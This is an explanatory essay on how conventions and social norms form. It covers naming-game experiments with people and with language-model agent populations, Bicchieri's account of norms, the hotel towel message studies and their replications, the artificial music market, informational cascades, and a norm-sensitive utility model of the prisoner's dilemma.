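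Centola and colleagues stress that the 25 per cent figure depends on the set-up. In their model, it falls when players have shorter memories and rises slightly when they are attached to the old convention. Players earned the same for matching on either name, so a player's switch does not show that she had come to like the new one.

### Language models play the game

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) ran the game with large language models. Each group had 24 agents, all copies of one model, and the available names were ten letters of the alphabet. Both agents gained 100 points if they chose the same name and lost 50 if they didn't. Before each choice, the agent was given the rules, an instruction to maximise its own points, and a record of its last five rounds, with no mention of a group.

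Groups built from each of the four models tested agreed on a single letter. Groups of up to 200 agents did too.

Some letters became the convention far more often than others, even though all carried the same reward. This was partly because some models were already more likely to choose certain letters. When the whole alphabet was available, agents with no history mostly chose A, and the group settled on A. But groups also settled on particular letters more often when the researchers could detect no bias in single agents.

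A version with only two letters, Q and M, shows how this can happen. In the first round, an agent running Llama 3.1 chose M 50.8 per cent of the time, which is too close to half to count as a leaning. It nearly always repeated its letter after a match and nearly always switched to its partner's after a mismatch, and neither habit favours M.

The difference appeared in the third round, among agents that had failed twice. Agents that had played M and then Q returned to M 85 per cent of the time, while those that had played Q and then M returned to Q only 45 per cent of the time. Averaged over the eight most likely histories, the chance of choosing M was now 56 per cent. More agents then met partners who were playing M, matched on it and kept it, until the group agreed. Testing single agents without any history could not have detected this difference.

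The same imbalance affected how many committed agents it took to overturn a convention. The share needed ranged from 2 per cent to 67 per cent of the group, depending on the model and on which letter the group was using. Some Llama 3.1 groups that started on the weaker letter abandoned it without any committed agents.

### Groups that go against their members

In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025), Flint, Aiello and colleagues extended this work to four models and eleven pairs of words, such as "her" and "his". They recorded how likely each model was to choose each word after every possible history, then simulated groups of agents that chose with those probabilities.

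Interaction sometimes strengthened the agents' initial leanings, sometimes produced a group preference where single agents had been neutral, and sometimes reversed the leanings. Single Llama agents leaned towards "straight" over "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". With "her" and "his", single agents behaved almost identically across all four models, but groups settled on "her" for two of the models and on "his" for the other two.

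Larger groups were also more predictable. When agents running GPT-4o chose between "White" and "African", the share of groups that settled on "African" rose from 63 to 100 per cent as group size increased. The size at which the result became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

The reason is that luck matters less in a large group. Let *x*ₖ be the share of agents whose memory holds history *k*, and let *P*ₖ(*i*, *j*) be the probability that an agent with history *i* has history *k* after meeting one with history *j*. In a very large group, the shares change according to

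d*x*ₖ/d*t* = −*x*ₖ + Σᵢ Σⱼ *x*ᵢ *x*ⱼ *P*ₖ(*i*, *j*).

The first term counts the agents that leave history *k* when they play another round, and the second counts those that arrive at it. The equation is deterministic, so groups that start the same way end the same way. But in a small group, a few chance matches early on can decide which convention wins.

In these simulations any agent could meet any other. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, used the same recorded probabilities but gave each agent a limited set of contacts. Of the 42 combinations of model and word pair that always reached agreement, 40 usually settled on the same word in every network. In the other two, both with GPT-4o, the usual winner depended on the network. In groups of 10,000, "she" always beat "he" when any agent could meet any other, but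 "he" won 95 per cent of the time when each agent had only four contacts.

Agreement took up to twelve times as long in sparse networks but usually still happened. The human groups in which each person had four contacts might also have agreed eventually, since they played only about 30 rounds, while the simulations allowed up to 100,000. In the most unequal network, a committed minority typically needed 3 per cent of the agents if it held the best-connected positions, 16 per cent if its positions were random, and 35 per cent if it held the worst-connected ones.

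Other networks of language models failed to agree on a single letter. In *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026) ran 432 games on networks of 16 agents, each with three contacts. In networks with tight clusters, groups often settled into a lasting mixture of letters, and they did so sooner when the agents had a longer memory.

Mehdizadeh and Hilbert also compared two explanations of how the agents chose. Suppose an agent has played P twice, and both partners played J. If it chooses the letter it expects its next partner to play, it will now play J. If it chooses based on which letters have worked for it before, it will avoid P but have no reason to prefer J to any other letter it hasn't tried. The agents' choices fitted the first explanation well, so an observer would need to estimate what the agents expected as well as what they were trying to gain.

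### Comparisons with people

Language models learn from text that includes research on these games. Christopher Barrie and Petter Törnberg objected that the models might therefore recognise the game and reproduce the known result. When they showed a model the instructions, it identified the task as a coordination game and predicted rapid agreement.

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, pointed out that the models they questioned took the game to have only one other player. The best strategy in that game is to stick to the first letter that works. If all 24 agents did so, different pairs would settle on different letters and the group would never agree. An agent that knew such games end in agreement still couldn't tell which letter would win. The reply is convincing about the choice of letter, but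 it does not show that the models would coordinate as readily in an unfamiliar game.

Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, tested twelve models on the naming game and other experiments with published human results. Agreement on a name was the only finding that held up well across changes to the set-up. At first, the agents seemed to agree without any negotiation, because they all saw the ten names in the same order and shared a tendency to pick certain ones. When each agent saw the names in its own order, agents running seven of the eight models tested still agreed but took one and a half to two and a half times as long, and agents running the eighth no longer agreed reliably. Flint Ashery and colleagues had shuffled the letters for every agent in every round, so a shared order cannot explain their results.

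### What the winning name shows

A single Llama agent with no history tends to choose a word other than "gay", yet a group of 24 can all end up saying "gay". Each agent responds to what its partners have said, and small asymmetries in those responses build up, so the group's choice is not an average of its members' initial leanings. A preference learner that watched all 24 agents say "gay" would still probably conclude that each of them favoured that word.

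Watching more groups might make an observer more likely to mistake a convention for a shared preference. If small groups settle on different words, the variation suggests that the outcome is partly arbitrary. But large groups of the same model settle on the same word every time, just as they would if they shared a preference for it.

The observer would do better to record what each member chooses before meeting anyone, and then how its choices change with different histories. We also know the agents' goal in this game, because the researchers told them to maximise their points. Nobody has yet shown that human groups go against their members' leanings in the same way, and Flint Ashery and colleagues suspect that the effect may be peculiar to language models.

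### Defining norms by behaviour

Lewis and Bicchieri define conventions by what people expect and prefer, which is hard to apply to a language model. Anagnou and Salge (2026), in *In Search of Machine Normativity*, propose a definition that avoids the difficulty. They build on work by the philosophers Evan Westra and Kristin Andrews, who wanted to look for norms in animals without assuming that animals think as people do. Anagnou and Salge use the word "norm" broadly, so that it includes conventions. They propose three tests:

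1. **Regularity.** Does behaviour in the group become more alike?
2. **Social maintenance.** If members can no longer reward or punish one another, does the regularity disappear? If it lasts, did such reactions sustain it earlier in the same group?
3. **Multiple equilibria.** If the group starts again under similar conditions, can it settle on something else?

Animals that all drink at the only water source in a dry landscape fail the second test, as do people who wear coats in winter. Trading firms that race to react fastest to price changes fail the third. Each firm races because its rivals do, but every such market moves towards the same result, the fastest speed that technology allows. Sharecropping in India passes all the tests. In a survey of more than 300 villages, nearly everyone in a village divided the harvest between landowner and labourer on the same terms, but the terms differed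 even between villages with similar soil and rainfall.

The naming game with 24 language-model agents also passes, since a mismatch costs both agents points and different runs can end with different letters. But in the very large groups that Flint and colleagues simulated, the same word always wins, so Anagnou and Salge do not count it as a norm. Lewis's approach suggests a different answer because, for some pairs of words, a group that started with the losing word would keep using it, so the agents would use either word if the others did. His question is more useful for working out what the agents are trying to do, and Anagnou and Salge's for predicting what a new group will settle on.

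Their definition also groups cases that Bicchieri separates. A player who loses 25 cents for a mismatch and a villager whose neighbours shun her for breaking a rule are both responding to other people's reactions, but only the villager's case requires her to believe that others think she ought to conform. An observer can use the three tests to find out whether reactions sustain a practice, but not whether anyone regards it as a duty.

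### Can repetition create a duty?

People sometimes stick to a convention when they may have an easier option. In *Experimental emergence of conventions in human dyads*, Mohan and Biro (2026) had pairs of people try to choose matching colours, and the pairs developed arbitrary colour rankings. They kept using these rankings even when they could see each other's screens, which offered a potentially simpler way to match. They may have done so out of habit, or because they had come to feel they owed it to each other to follow the rankings.

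In *How history and convention create norms*, Guala and Mittone (2010) tested whether repetition gives a convention moral force, as Gilbert's objection to Lewis would suggest. Groups of three chose between a red and a blue button, and each player earned 10 tokens if all three chose the same colour. About two-thirds of the players chose red in the first round, and red was twice as likely as blue to become the convention. As Guala explains, the red button was on the left, where people tend to look first, so its success need not mean that the players liked red.

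After nine rounds, the researchers secretly offered one player in each group a new choice. If she kept to the group's colour, all three would get 200 tokens. If she switched, she would get 300 and the others nothing. The others would learn what she had done, but the game was over and they would not meet again. Only 29 per cent switched.

Fairness or kindness alone could explain this. So the researchers gave other people the same choice with no earlier rounds, after two partners had already picked a colour, and 68 per cent switched. Guala concludes that playing together had given the convention a force of its own, which Lewis's theory leaves out. He doubts that habit explains the result, because in a related experiment with four such temptations, players conformed about as often in the last as in the first.

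The comparison does not rule out that nine rounds of earning money together made players kinder to those particular partners, whatever colour they had been choosing. To separate this effect from that of the convention, researchers could let groups earn money together on a task that involves no convention and then offer them the same temptation.

The experiment also treated players' behavior as evidence of a sense of duty, without measuring what they thought others expected. In *How norms emerge from conventions (and change)*, Przepiorka and colleagues (2022) asked players directly what they thought people should do, what they believed others thought, and whether they approved of what others did. Conventions gained normative force even within a short experiment and became harder to change, especially when they led to equal outcomes and the new incentives differed little from the old.

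In Guala and Mittone's first nine rounds, a player who cared only about her own tokens would have pressed the same button as one who felt bound to her group. Later, 71 per cent of players turned down the extra 100, though an observer who inferred from those rounds that players wanted only tokens would have expected all of them to take it.

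## Hotel towels and hit songs: descriptive norms

In the naming game, both players want to match. In fashion, often only the follower does. Bicchieri's idea of a descriptive norm covers both situations. In *The Rules We Live By*, she writes that such a norm exists if enough people in a group meet two conditions:

- They know the rule and the kind of situation it applies to.
- They prefer to follow it on condition that enough of the others do.

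The group follows the norm if enough of these people also expect the others to follow it. That expectation may be wrong. Most women in the 1960s would not have worn miniskirts unless they thought miniskirts were "in", and Bicchieri suggests that a vocal minority or a celebrity can be enough to create that impression.

She models imitation as a game, using the miniskirt as an example. Each cell of the table lists the follower's payoff first and the trendsetter's second.

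| | Trendsetter wears miniskirt | Trendsetter wears long skirt | Trendsetter wears trousers |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Follower wears miniskirt** | 1, 2 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| **Follower wears long skirt** | 0, 2 | 2, 1 | 0, 1 |
| **Follower wears trousers** | 0, 2 | 0, 1 | 2, 1 |

The follower wants to match the trendsetter, but she gets less from matching in a miniskirt because she would have to buy one. The trendsetter likes new things and gets a payoff of 2 from a miniskirt whatever the follower wears. So the trendsetter wears a miniskirt and the follower buys one, although the follower would have been happier if long skirts had stayed in fashion. An observer who saw them both in miniskirts and concluded that both preferred them would be right only about the trendsetter.

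Bicchieri writes that this game has three equilibria and that none is strict, meaning that someone could deviate without being worse off. That does not fit the payoffs in the table, because the trendsetter would always switch to a miniskirt. It would be true if she were equally happy in any outfit. The fashion would then not be a convention, because she could change her clothes without being worse off. But every convention is a descriptive norm, because the people who follow it expect others to do so and would prefer to stop if the others stopped.

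Nobody blames a person for ignoring a descriptive norm. Bicchieri writes that if she were the only one of her colleagues to keep her retirement savings out of the stock market, they would at worst think she was too cautious.

### Cialdini's terms

Psychologists often use "descriptive norm" more broadly. Robert Cialdini uses it to mean what people see most others doing or believe they do. He contrasts it with an injunctive norm, which is what people believe others approve or disapprove of.

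Bicchieri and Dimant's *Nudging with Care* (2019) objects that these definitions ignore whether people's choices depend on such beliefs. Using an umbrella in the rain is a descriptive norm in Cialdini's sense, because most people do it and everyone knows it. Bicchieri would call it a custom, like wearing a coat in winter. Similarly, an injunctive norm may be either a social norm or a moral norm in her terms.

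The distinction matters for campaigns that tell people what others do, because such messages can work only if some people's preferences depend on what they expect of others. Someone who learns that most people carry umbrellas has no new reason to carry one. Cialdini's terms are still useful for describing the messages themselves, since we can tell whether a poster is about what people do or what they approve of without knowing how readers will respond.

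### The towel experiments

Hotels often ask guests to reuse their towels for the sake of the environment. Goldstein, Cialdini and Griskevicius (2008), in *A Room with a Viewpoint*, tested whether mentioning other guests would make people more likely to do so. They put one of two cards in each of 190 rooms in an American hotel. One was headed "Help save the environment" and asked guests to show their respect for nature. The other was headed "Join your fellow guests in helping to save the environment" and added that almost 75 per cent of guests took part when asked.

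Room attendants recorded whether guests reused a towel on the first day they could. The reuse rate was 35.1 per cent among guests with the environmental card and 44.1 per cent among those with the majority card. If the cards had made no difference, a gap this large would occur by chance about one time in 20.

If the majority card discouraged nobody from reusing towels, then about 35 in every 100 guests would have reused a towel with either card, 9 only with the majority card, and 56 with neither. The 35 do not necessarily have unconditional preferences, since some of them may have assumed all along that other guests reused their towels.

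In a second experiment at the same hotel, the researchers compared five cards. Four gave a figure of about 75 per cent, but each invited guests to join a different group.

| Card | Guests who reused a towel |
|---|---|
| Environmental appeal only | 37.2% |
| "Fellow guests" | 44.0% |
| "Fellow citizens" | 43.5% |
| "Men and women" | 40.9% |
| "Fellow guests", with the figure for guests who had stayed in the same room | 49.3% |

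The same-room card did best, although the previous occupants of a room are no better a guide to what to do than guests across the hall. People also don't seem to care about belonging to this group. When 53 other people rated how important being a guest in a particular room was to their identity, their average answer was 1.96 out of 7. Goldstein and colleagues suggest that people are used to treating local behaviour as the best guide, and do so even when it isn't. They could not test this explanation because they had no way to question the hotel guests.

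### Did the results hold up?

Bohner and Schlüter (2014), in *A Room with a Viewpoint Revisited*, repeated the comparison in two German hotels and found no advantage for the majority cards. In the larger hotel, 83.7 per cent of guests reused a towel with the environmental card and 81.9 per cent with a majority card. The same-room version of the majority card had a lower reuse rate than the general version, 78.0 per cent against 85.6. In the smaller hotel, 64.3 per cent reused a towel with no card, 76.5 per cent with a majority card and 93.3 per cent with the environmental card, though only 30 guests were in that last group.

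A figure of 75 per cent may have been too low to impress guests who reused their towels this often, but when the researchers asked 64 local people to guess the share of guests who reuse towels, the average answer was 46 per cent. The card should therefore have raised most guests' expectations. If it did, the German guests probably had reasons to reuse towels that did not depend on other guests, perhaps a custom or a moral norm. But anyone can blame a failed message on such unconditional preferences if nobody measured them beforehand.

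Other attempts gave mixed results. Schultz, Khazian and Zaleski (2008), in *Using Normative Social Influence to Promote Conservation Among Hotel Guests*, ran three experiments at an American resort. Bohner and Schlüter report that in the first, telling guests only what others did had no effect, but a card that also mentioned what other guests approved of raised reuse. We would expect this if towel reuse was closer to a social norm for these guests. In alpine resorts in Austria and Switzerland, guests who saw the same-room message again used fewer towels than those who saw the general one, 1.05 a day against 1.63, but guests who saw the environmental message came in between, at 1.32. Ekelund and Bergquist (2023), in *Hotels re-explored*, found that appeals to reciprocity and social norms had no significant effect on whether 2,004 people intended to reuse towels, perhaps because so many already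 did.

Researchers have also disagreed about how to combine the results. Scheibehenne, Jamil and Wagenmakers pooled seven towel studies and found that the data were about 37 times as likely if majority messages worked than if they didn't. Carlsson, Schimmack and colleagues (2017), in *Bayes Factors From Pooled Data Are No Substitute for Bayesian Meta-Analysis*, objected that this treated all the guests as if they had taken part in a single study. With this method, adding a third study to the first two raised the estimated effect, even though the third study had found a smaller effect than either of the others. Carlsson and colleagues kept the studies separate and found the data only 7 to 12 times as likely if the messages worked, assuming the effect was the same in every hotel. When they allowed the effect to vary even a little between hotels, the evidence became moderate or inconclusive.

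The latest estimates are lower still. Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues (2026), in *No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change*, tried to correct for publication bias, journals' tendency to favor experiments that found an effect. For 18 estimates of towel campaigns of all kinds, the correction cut the average effect from 0.168 standard deviations to 0.023. For 32 estimates of messages, about towels and other matters, that compared people with others, it cut the effect from 0.077 to 0.008. The nine-point gap in the first towel experiment is about 0.2 on the same scale.

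The corrected figure for towels is uncertain, with a 95 per cent interval from slightly below zero to 0.228, but research on health supports it. Papakonstantinou, Flecke and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analysis of the effectiveness of social norms messaging*, combined 89 studies and found a small average effect, which disappeared after a similar correction. They also note a lack of studies that checked whether the messages had changed what people believed about others, so when a message fails, we can't tell whether readers did not believe it or did not care.

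A printed message about what most people do probably has little effect on average, and the first towel experiments probably overstated that effect. People may still copy one another often, since a hotel card is a weak way to change what people expect. Copying shows up much more clearly when people can see what others have chosen.

### The music market

For *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) set up a website where 14,341 people could listen to unknown songs and download the ones they wanted. They assigned visitors at random. Some saw no information about other people's choices. The rest joined one of several parallel groups and could see how often earlier members of their group had downloaded each song.

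When people could see the download counts, the most popular songs took a larger share of all downloads, and it was harder to predict which songs these would be. The same song could be a hit in one group and do badly in another. Both effects grew when the researchers made the social influence stronger.

Because listeners were assigned to groups at random, the groups had much the same tastes. A few early downloads must therefore have given some songs a lead, which later listeners noticed and added to. A preference learner that treated downloads as a direct measure of liking would wrongly conclude that the groups had different tastes.

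Quality still made some difference. The best songs, judged by the choices of people who saw no counts, rarely did badly, and the worst rarely did well, but almost any result was possible for the rest.

In *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), Salganik and Watts reversed the popularity ranking, so that new visitors saw the least popular songs at the top. For most songs the false popularity became real, but the very best songs eventually recovered. *Self Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* (Van de Rijt, 2019) describes how such a recovery can happen. If enough people ignore the ranking and choose the better option, it becomes more popular, which encourages others to choose it too.

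### Learning from others and fitting in

People may copy a choice because they think others know something they don't, or because they want to be like the others. The psychologists Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard separated these motives in 1955. Bicchieri and Dimant illustrate the first with a shopper who reads other customers' reviews of refrigerators, and the second with a boy who gets a tattoo so that a group will accept him. The shopper doesn't care about owning the same refrigerator as other people, and would ignore the reviews if she learned that the reviewers had never used the refrigerators.

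A whole crowd can make the wrong choice even when everyone copies others only to learn from them. *The Rules We Live By* suggests that such informational cascades, an idea it credits to the economist Abhijit Banerjee, may explain why some inefficient descriptive norms persist.

Suppose two restaurants, A and B, stand side by side, and A is better. A hundred people arrive one at a time. Each has a private tip that is right two-thirds of the time. They can see where earlier arrivals went but don't know what tips those people had. If the evidence is evenly balanced, they follow their own tip.

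1. The first person has a bad tip and goes to B.
2. The second also has a bad tip and goes to B. If her tip had favoured A, the evidence would have been balanced and she would have gone to A, so anyone watching can work out what her tip was.
3. The third has a tip for A. But she knows of two tips for B, which makes the odds 2 to 1 that B is better. She goes to B.
4. The fourth knows that the third would have gone to B whatever her tip was, so she learns nothing from that choice. She is in the same position as the third, and so is everyone after her.

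All hundred people eat at B, although about 65 of the last 98 had tips favoring A. The crowd reflects only the first two people's tips, so it is weaker evidence for B than it seems.

The first two tips are both wrong with probability 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9 and both right with probability 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9. If they differ, they cancel out and the next two people start afresh. The crowd therefore ends up at the worse restaurant with probability (1/9)/(1/9 + 4/9) = 1/5. If all hundred people had compared their tips and gone with the majority, they would have chosen wrongly less than one time in a thousand.

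Such a crowd is also easy to redirect. If the fiftieth person announced that her tip was for A, the next person with a tip for A would find the evidence balanced and go to A. People who had come to B to be with the others would be harder to move, because they might all know that A was better and still stay until they expected the rest to leave.

### The reflection problem

Outside experiments, we often know only how different groups behave on average. In 1993 the economist Charles Manski showed how little this can tell us about social influence. People may behave like the rest of their group because they follow it, or because its members have similar tastes or circumstances. Manski called this the reflection problem. He compared it to watching a man and his reflection move together without knowing how mirrors work, so that we cannot tell which is following the other.

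Take the towels again. Suppose that a guest reuses her towel with probability *t* + *bm*. Here *m* is the share of guests in her hotel who reuse theirs, which we assume she knows, and *b* is how strongly she responds to it. Everything else goes into *t*, including her own views about the environment and whether the bathroom has a good place to dry towels. If *T* is the average of *t* across guests, then the average for the hotel is

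*m* = *T* + *bm*, so *m* = *T*/(1 − *b*).

About 80 per cent of guests reused a towel in the German hotels and about 40 per cent in the American one. If guests ignore one another, *b* is 0 and *T* is 80 per cent in Germany and 40 per cent in America. If *b* is 0.5, *T* is 40 per cent in Germany and 20 per cent in America. Both explanations fit these averages exactly, and averages from more hotels would not help us choose between them, because each new hotel has its own unknown *T*.

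The two explanations have different practical consequences. Suppose that better towel rails raised everyone's *t* by 5 percentage points. Reuse would then rise by 5 points if *b* was 0, but by 10 if *b* was 0.5, because each guest would also respond to the increase in other guests' reuse.

An experiment can avoid the problem by changing only what people expect. If a card raised guests' estimate of *m* from 45 to 75 per cent, and reuse then rose by 9 percentage points, *b* would be 9/30 = 0.3. The towel experiments came close to this design, but the researchers did not measure how much the cards changed guests' estimates.

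### From popularity to liking

A popular song is probably not one of the worst, but when people can see one another's choices, its exact rank is weak evidence of how much they like it. A better measure is how often people choose it when they know nothing about its popularity. The difference between that figure and how often people choose it when they can see others' choices estimates the effect of copying.

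Running several groups in parallel shows how far success depends on chance. But even if every group makes the same choice, the members may not individually prefer it, as happened with the language models in the naming game. Researchers therefore also need to know what each member chooses without seeing the others' choices.

Neither design shows why people copy. To find out, researchers could let people hear two songs in full, ask privately which they prefer, and only then reveal the download counts. Someone who just wanted to know which song she would enjoy would then have little use for the counts. Someone who said she preferred the less popular song but downloaded the more popular one would probably want something besides the music, such as being able to talk about it with friends.

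## The prisoner's dilemma: Bicchieri's account of social norms

A driver who keeps right gets what she wants, given where the other cars are, but a person who follows a social norm often gives something up. Bicchieri's main example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect without knowing what the other will choose. An appendix to *The Rules We Live By* uses the following payoffs, which we can read as amounts of money.

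| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 4 |
| **A defects** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Player A does better by defecting whatever B does. Defecting gets her 4 instead of 2 if B cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if B defects. The same is true of B. So if both care only about their own money, they both defect and get 1 each, although they could have had 2 each by cooperating. Bicchieri (2014) points out in *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations* that taxes create a similar problem for many people at once, because someone who does not pay can still use the services that others pay for.

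In experiments, however, many people cooperate, at least at first. Bicchieri argues that they are following a norm of cooperation, and that this gives them different preferences from the ones in the table.

### When a social norm exists

Her 2006 definition covers rules for situations that we can model as mixed-motive games, such as the prisoner's dilemma. A rule of this kind is a social norm in a group if enough of the members meet two conditions:

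1. **Contingency.** They know that the rule exists and that it applies to this kind of situation.
2. **Conditional preference.** They prefer to follow the rule in such situations, on condition that they have both of these expectations:
   - **Empirical expectations.** They believe that enough of the group follow the rule.
   - **Normative expectations.** They believe that enough of the group expect them to follow it. Some people will follow the rule only if they also believe that these others want them to, and may reward or punish them. Bicchieri calls this second version "normative expectations with sanctions".

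The contingency condition matters because people apply a norm to some situations and not to others. Someone who always returns favours may feel no duty to return one that was really a bribe. Most people would not allocate donated organs by the rules they use to allocate places on a PhD programme. So a person who cooperates in one experiment and defects in a very similar one may have the same preferences in both, but think that a norm of cooperation applies only to the first.

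The second condition does not require people to have these expectations, so a norm can exist even if nobody follows it, as with the thank-you notes that Gilbert's dinner guests no longer write. Suppose that 80 out of 100 villagers would share food with their neighbours if they thought that the others shared and expected them to. After several bad harvests, only ten still believe that the others share and expect this of them. The village has a norm of sharing, but hardly anyone follows it.

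The starving Ik avoided situations where their norms of sharing applied, rather than breaking those norms. Fear of thieves might explain why they hunted alone, but not why they mended their roofs at night, so the night-time repairs are better evidence that a norm existed.

People can also follow a norm because they are wrong about what others do. *The Rules We Live By* gives the example of a norm against sex before marriage. People can't see whether their neighbours obey it, so they judge by the number of teenage pregnancies. If couples use contraception, few will get pregnant, and everyone may keep believing that the norm has wide support. Bicchieri suspects that such norms last longer than others for this reason, and that they may collapse quickly once people learn how many have been breaking them.

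### Two meanings of "expect"

In the 2006 definition, others "expect" a person to conform, which can mean two things. If I have cleaned the shared bathroom every Sunday for a year, my housemates may predict that I will clean it next Sunday, and they may also think that I ought to. Although Bicchieri reserves "normative expectation" for beliefs about duties, one passage in the chapter allows that the belief may be about a prediction.

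Predictions are not enough to make something a social norm, since people also predict that others will wear coats in winter. Lahno (2016), in *Norms as Equilibria*, points out that "expectation" in Bicchieri's account can mean either a prediction or a belief about what someone ought to do, and notes that her later publications drop the first meaning. Bicchieri and Sontuoso (2020), in *Game-Theoretic Accounts of Social Norms*, accordingly say that a person has the relevant normative expectation if she believes that sufficiently many others believe she ought to conform.

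### How a norm changes the game

When players have the right expectations, the sums of money stay the same but the players no longer rank the outcomes by money alone. Bicchieri's appendix represents this with a norm-based utility function. In a two-player game it comes to

*u* = *m* − *kL*,

where *m* is the player's own money and *L* is the loss that a breach of the norm causes to the victim. The number *k* is zero or more, and measures how sensitive the player is to the norm. (With more players, *L* is the largest loss that anyone other than the norm-breaker suffers.)

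The norm in this example is to cooperate if the other player cooperates. Nobody breaks it when both cooperate or when both defect, so *L* is 0 in those cases. When only one player defects, the other gets 0 instead of 2, so *L* is 2. Player A then values the four outcomes as follows:

- Both cooperate: 2
- Only A defects: 4 − 2*k*
- Only B defects: −2*k*
- Both defect: 1

The term −2*k* appears in both of the middle lines because a sensitive player dislikes being the victim of a breach as well as committing one. If both players have a *k* of 2, the game becomes:

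| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | −4, 0 |
| **A defects** | 0, −4 | 1, 1 |

Mutual cooperation is now an equilibrium, since a player who switched to defecting would get 0 instead of 2. In general, it is stable when *k* is greater than 1 for both players, because 4 − 2*k* is then less than 2. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium too, because cooperating with a defector gives −2*k*, which is always worse than 1. The players are therefore in a coordination game, like two drivers on a narrow road, except that one of the two equilibria is better for both of them. Bicchieri stresses that it became a coordination game only when the players became sensitive to the norm. A convention, by contrast, solves a coordination problem that people already had.

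The *k* needed for cooperation depends on the money at stake. Lahno's version of the game gives players 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Defecting on a cooperator therefore gains a player 2 and costs the victim 3, so any *k* above 2/3 is enough. A player whose *k* is 0.8 would cooperate with a cooperator in Lahno's game but defect in Bicchieri's, although she cares about the norm equally in both.

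It would help to measure *k* separately instead of inferring it from the cooperation it is supposed to explain. *Norms Make Preferences Social* introduces a method for doing this in which participants have money at stake. The study relates each person's norm sensitivity to how she plays in several games about sharing, trust and contributing to a common fund.

### How sure a cooperator must be

A sensitive player still has to decide whether the other player will cooperate. Let *p* be the probability that he will. Her average payoffs are then

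- 2*p* − 2*k*(1 − *p*) if she cooperates, and
- (4 − 2*k*)*p* + (1 − *p*) if she defects.

Cooperating is better when the first is greater than the second. For a player whose *k* is greater than 1, this simplifies to

*p* > (2*k* + 1)/(4*k* − 1).

With a *k* of 2, she needs to be more than 5/7 (about 71 per cent) sure, and with a *k* of 3, more than 7/11 (about 64 per cent) sure. The threshold falls as *k* rises but always stays above one half.

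Bicchieri's appendix gives the threshold in this example as one half, but that does not fit the example's payoffs. If *k* is 2 and the other player is equally likely to cooperate or defect, cooperating is worth (2 − 4)/2 = −1 on average and defecting is worth (0 + 1)/2 = 0.5, so the first player should defect. Bicchieri also states the threshold as a probability that the other player is sensitive to the norm. This is not quite the probability that he will cooperate, because a sensitive player may still defect if he is not sure enough about the first player. So the probability that he is sensitive must also be above 5/7, and perhaps well above it, for the first player to cooperate.

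The threshold is this high because the player minds being cheated so much. If *k* applied only when she broke the norm, being cheated would be worth 0 to her instead of −2*k*, and she would cooperate whenever *p* was above 1/(2*k* − 1), which is one-third when *k* is 2. Two people could therefore feel equally bad about cheating others and both think the other player is 60 per cent likely to cooperate, yet only the one who minds being cheated less would cooperate. An observer who saw the other defect might wrongly conclude that she did not care about the norm.

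Bicchieri uses this uncertainty to explain a common result in repeated experiments, where many players cooperate at first but quickly stop once some of the others defect. Suppose a player with a *k* of 2 starts out 80 per cent sure of her partners, and a few defections reduce this to 60 per cent. She will switch to defecting even though her attitude to the norm has not changed. The later model by Bicchieri and Sontuoso includes this dependence more directly by setting the effect of the norm to zero for a player who does not expect the others to follow any rule.

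Hardly anyone makes such calculations before deciding whether to cooperate. Bicchieri calls her account a "rational reconstruction", and thinks that people mostly follow norms automatically, as default rules triggered by cues in the situation. They may notice the beliefs behind their behaviour only when someone surprises them. The account can still be tested, because it predicts that people will behave differently if those beliefs change.

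### Four kinds of player

Someone who cooperates in a single round gives up money, so she is not selfish in the narrow sense, but she is not necessarily following a norm either. *The Rules We Live By* compares how four kinds of player would rank the outcomes.

| Player | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Selfish** | Only she defects | Both cooperate | Both defect | Only the other defects |
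| **Benevolent** | Both cooperate | Both defect | Only the other defects | Only she defects |
| **Altruistic** | Only the other defects | Both cooperate | Both defect | Only she defects |
| **Norm-following** | Both cooperate | Both defect | Only she defects | Only the other defects |

The altruist wants whatever the other player wants. Bicchieri assumes that the other player is selfish and would most like to defect while the altruist cooperates, so that is the altruist's favorite outcome too. The benevolent player cares about both players and enjoys returning the other's cooperation. The norm follower's ranking matches the utility function if *k* is above 1.5. If *k* is between 1 and 1.5, she ranks defecting alone above mutual defection, but she still does best by cooperating with a cooperator.

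We can separate some of these players by varying what they expect. If they are sure that the other player will cooperate, everyone but the selfish player will cooperate. If they are sure that he will defect, only the altruist will cooperate. The benevolent player makes the same choice as the norm follower in both cases.

Bicchieri suggests a further experiment to distinguish a benevolent person from a norm follower. The experimenter tells the subject that the other player will choose second and will have to do the opposite of whatever she does. She must then either cheat him and get 4, or let him cheat her and get 0. A benevolent person should prefer to be the victim, provided that she does not lose too much. A norm follower has no reason to make this sacrifice. Under the utility function, she prefers to cheat for every value of *k*, because 4 − 2*k* is always 4 more than −2*k*.

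The test works less well if a person is both benevolent and a norm follower, which Bicchieri accepts is possible. Such a person might let the other player cheat her, which would show that she is benevolent but not whether she also follows the norm. It could help to look at large, anonymous groups, where one contribution makes no noticeable difference to anybody. Bicchieri says that benevolence gives people little reason to contribute in such a group, but a norm may still give them one.

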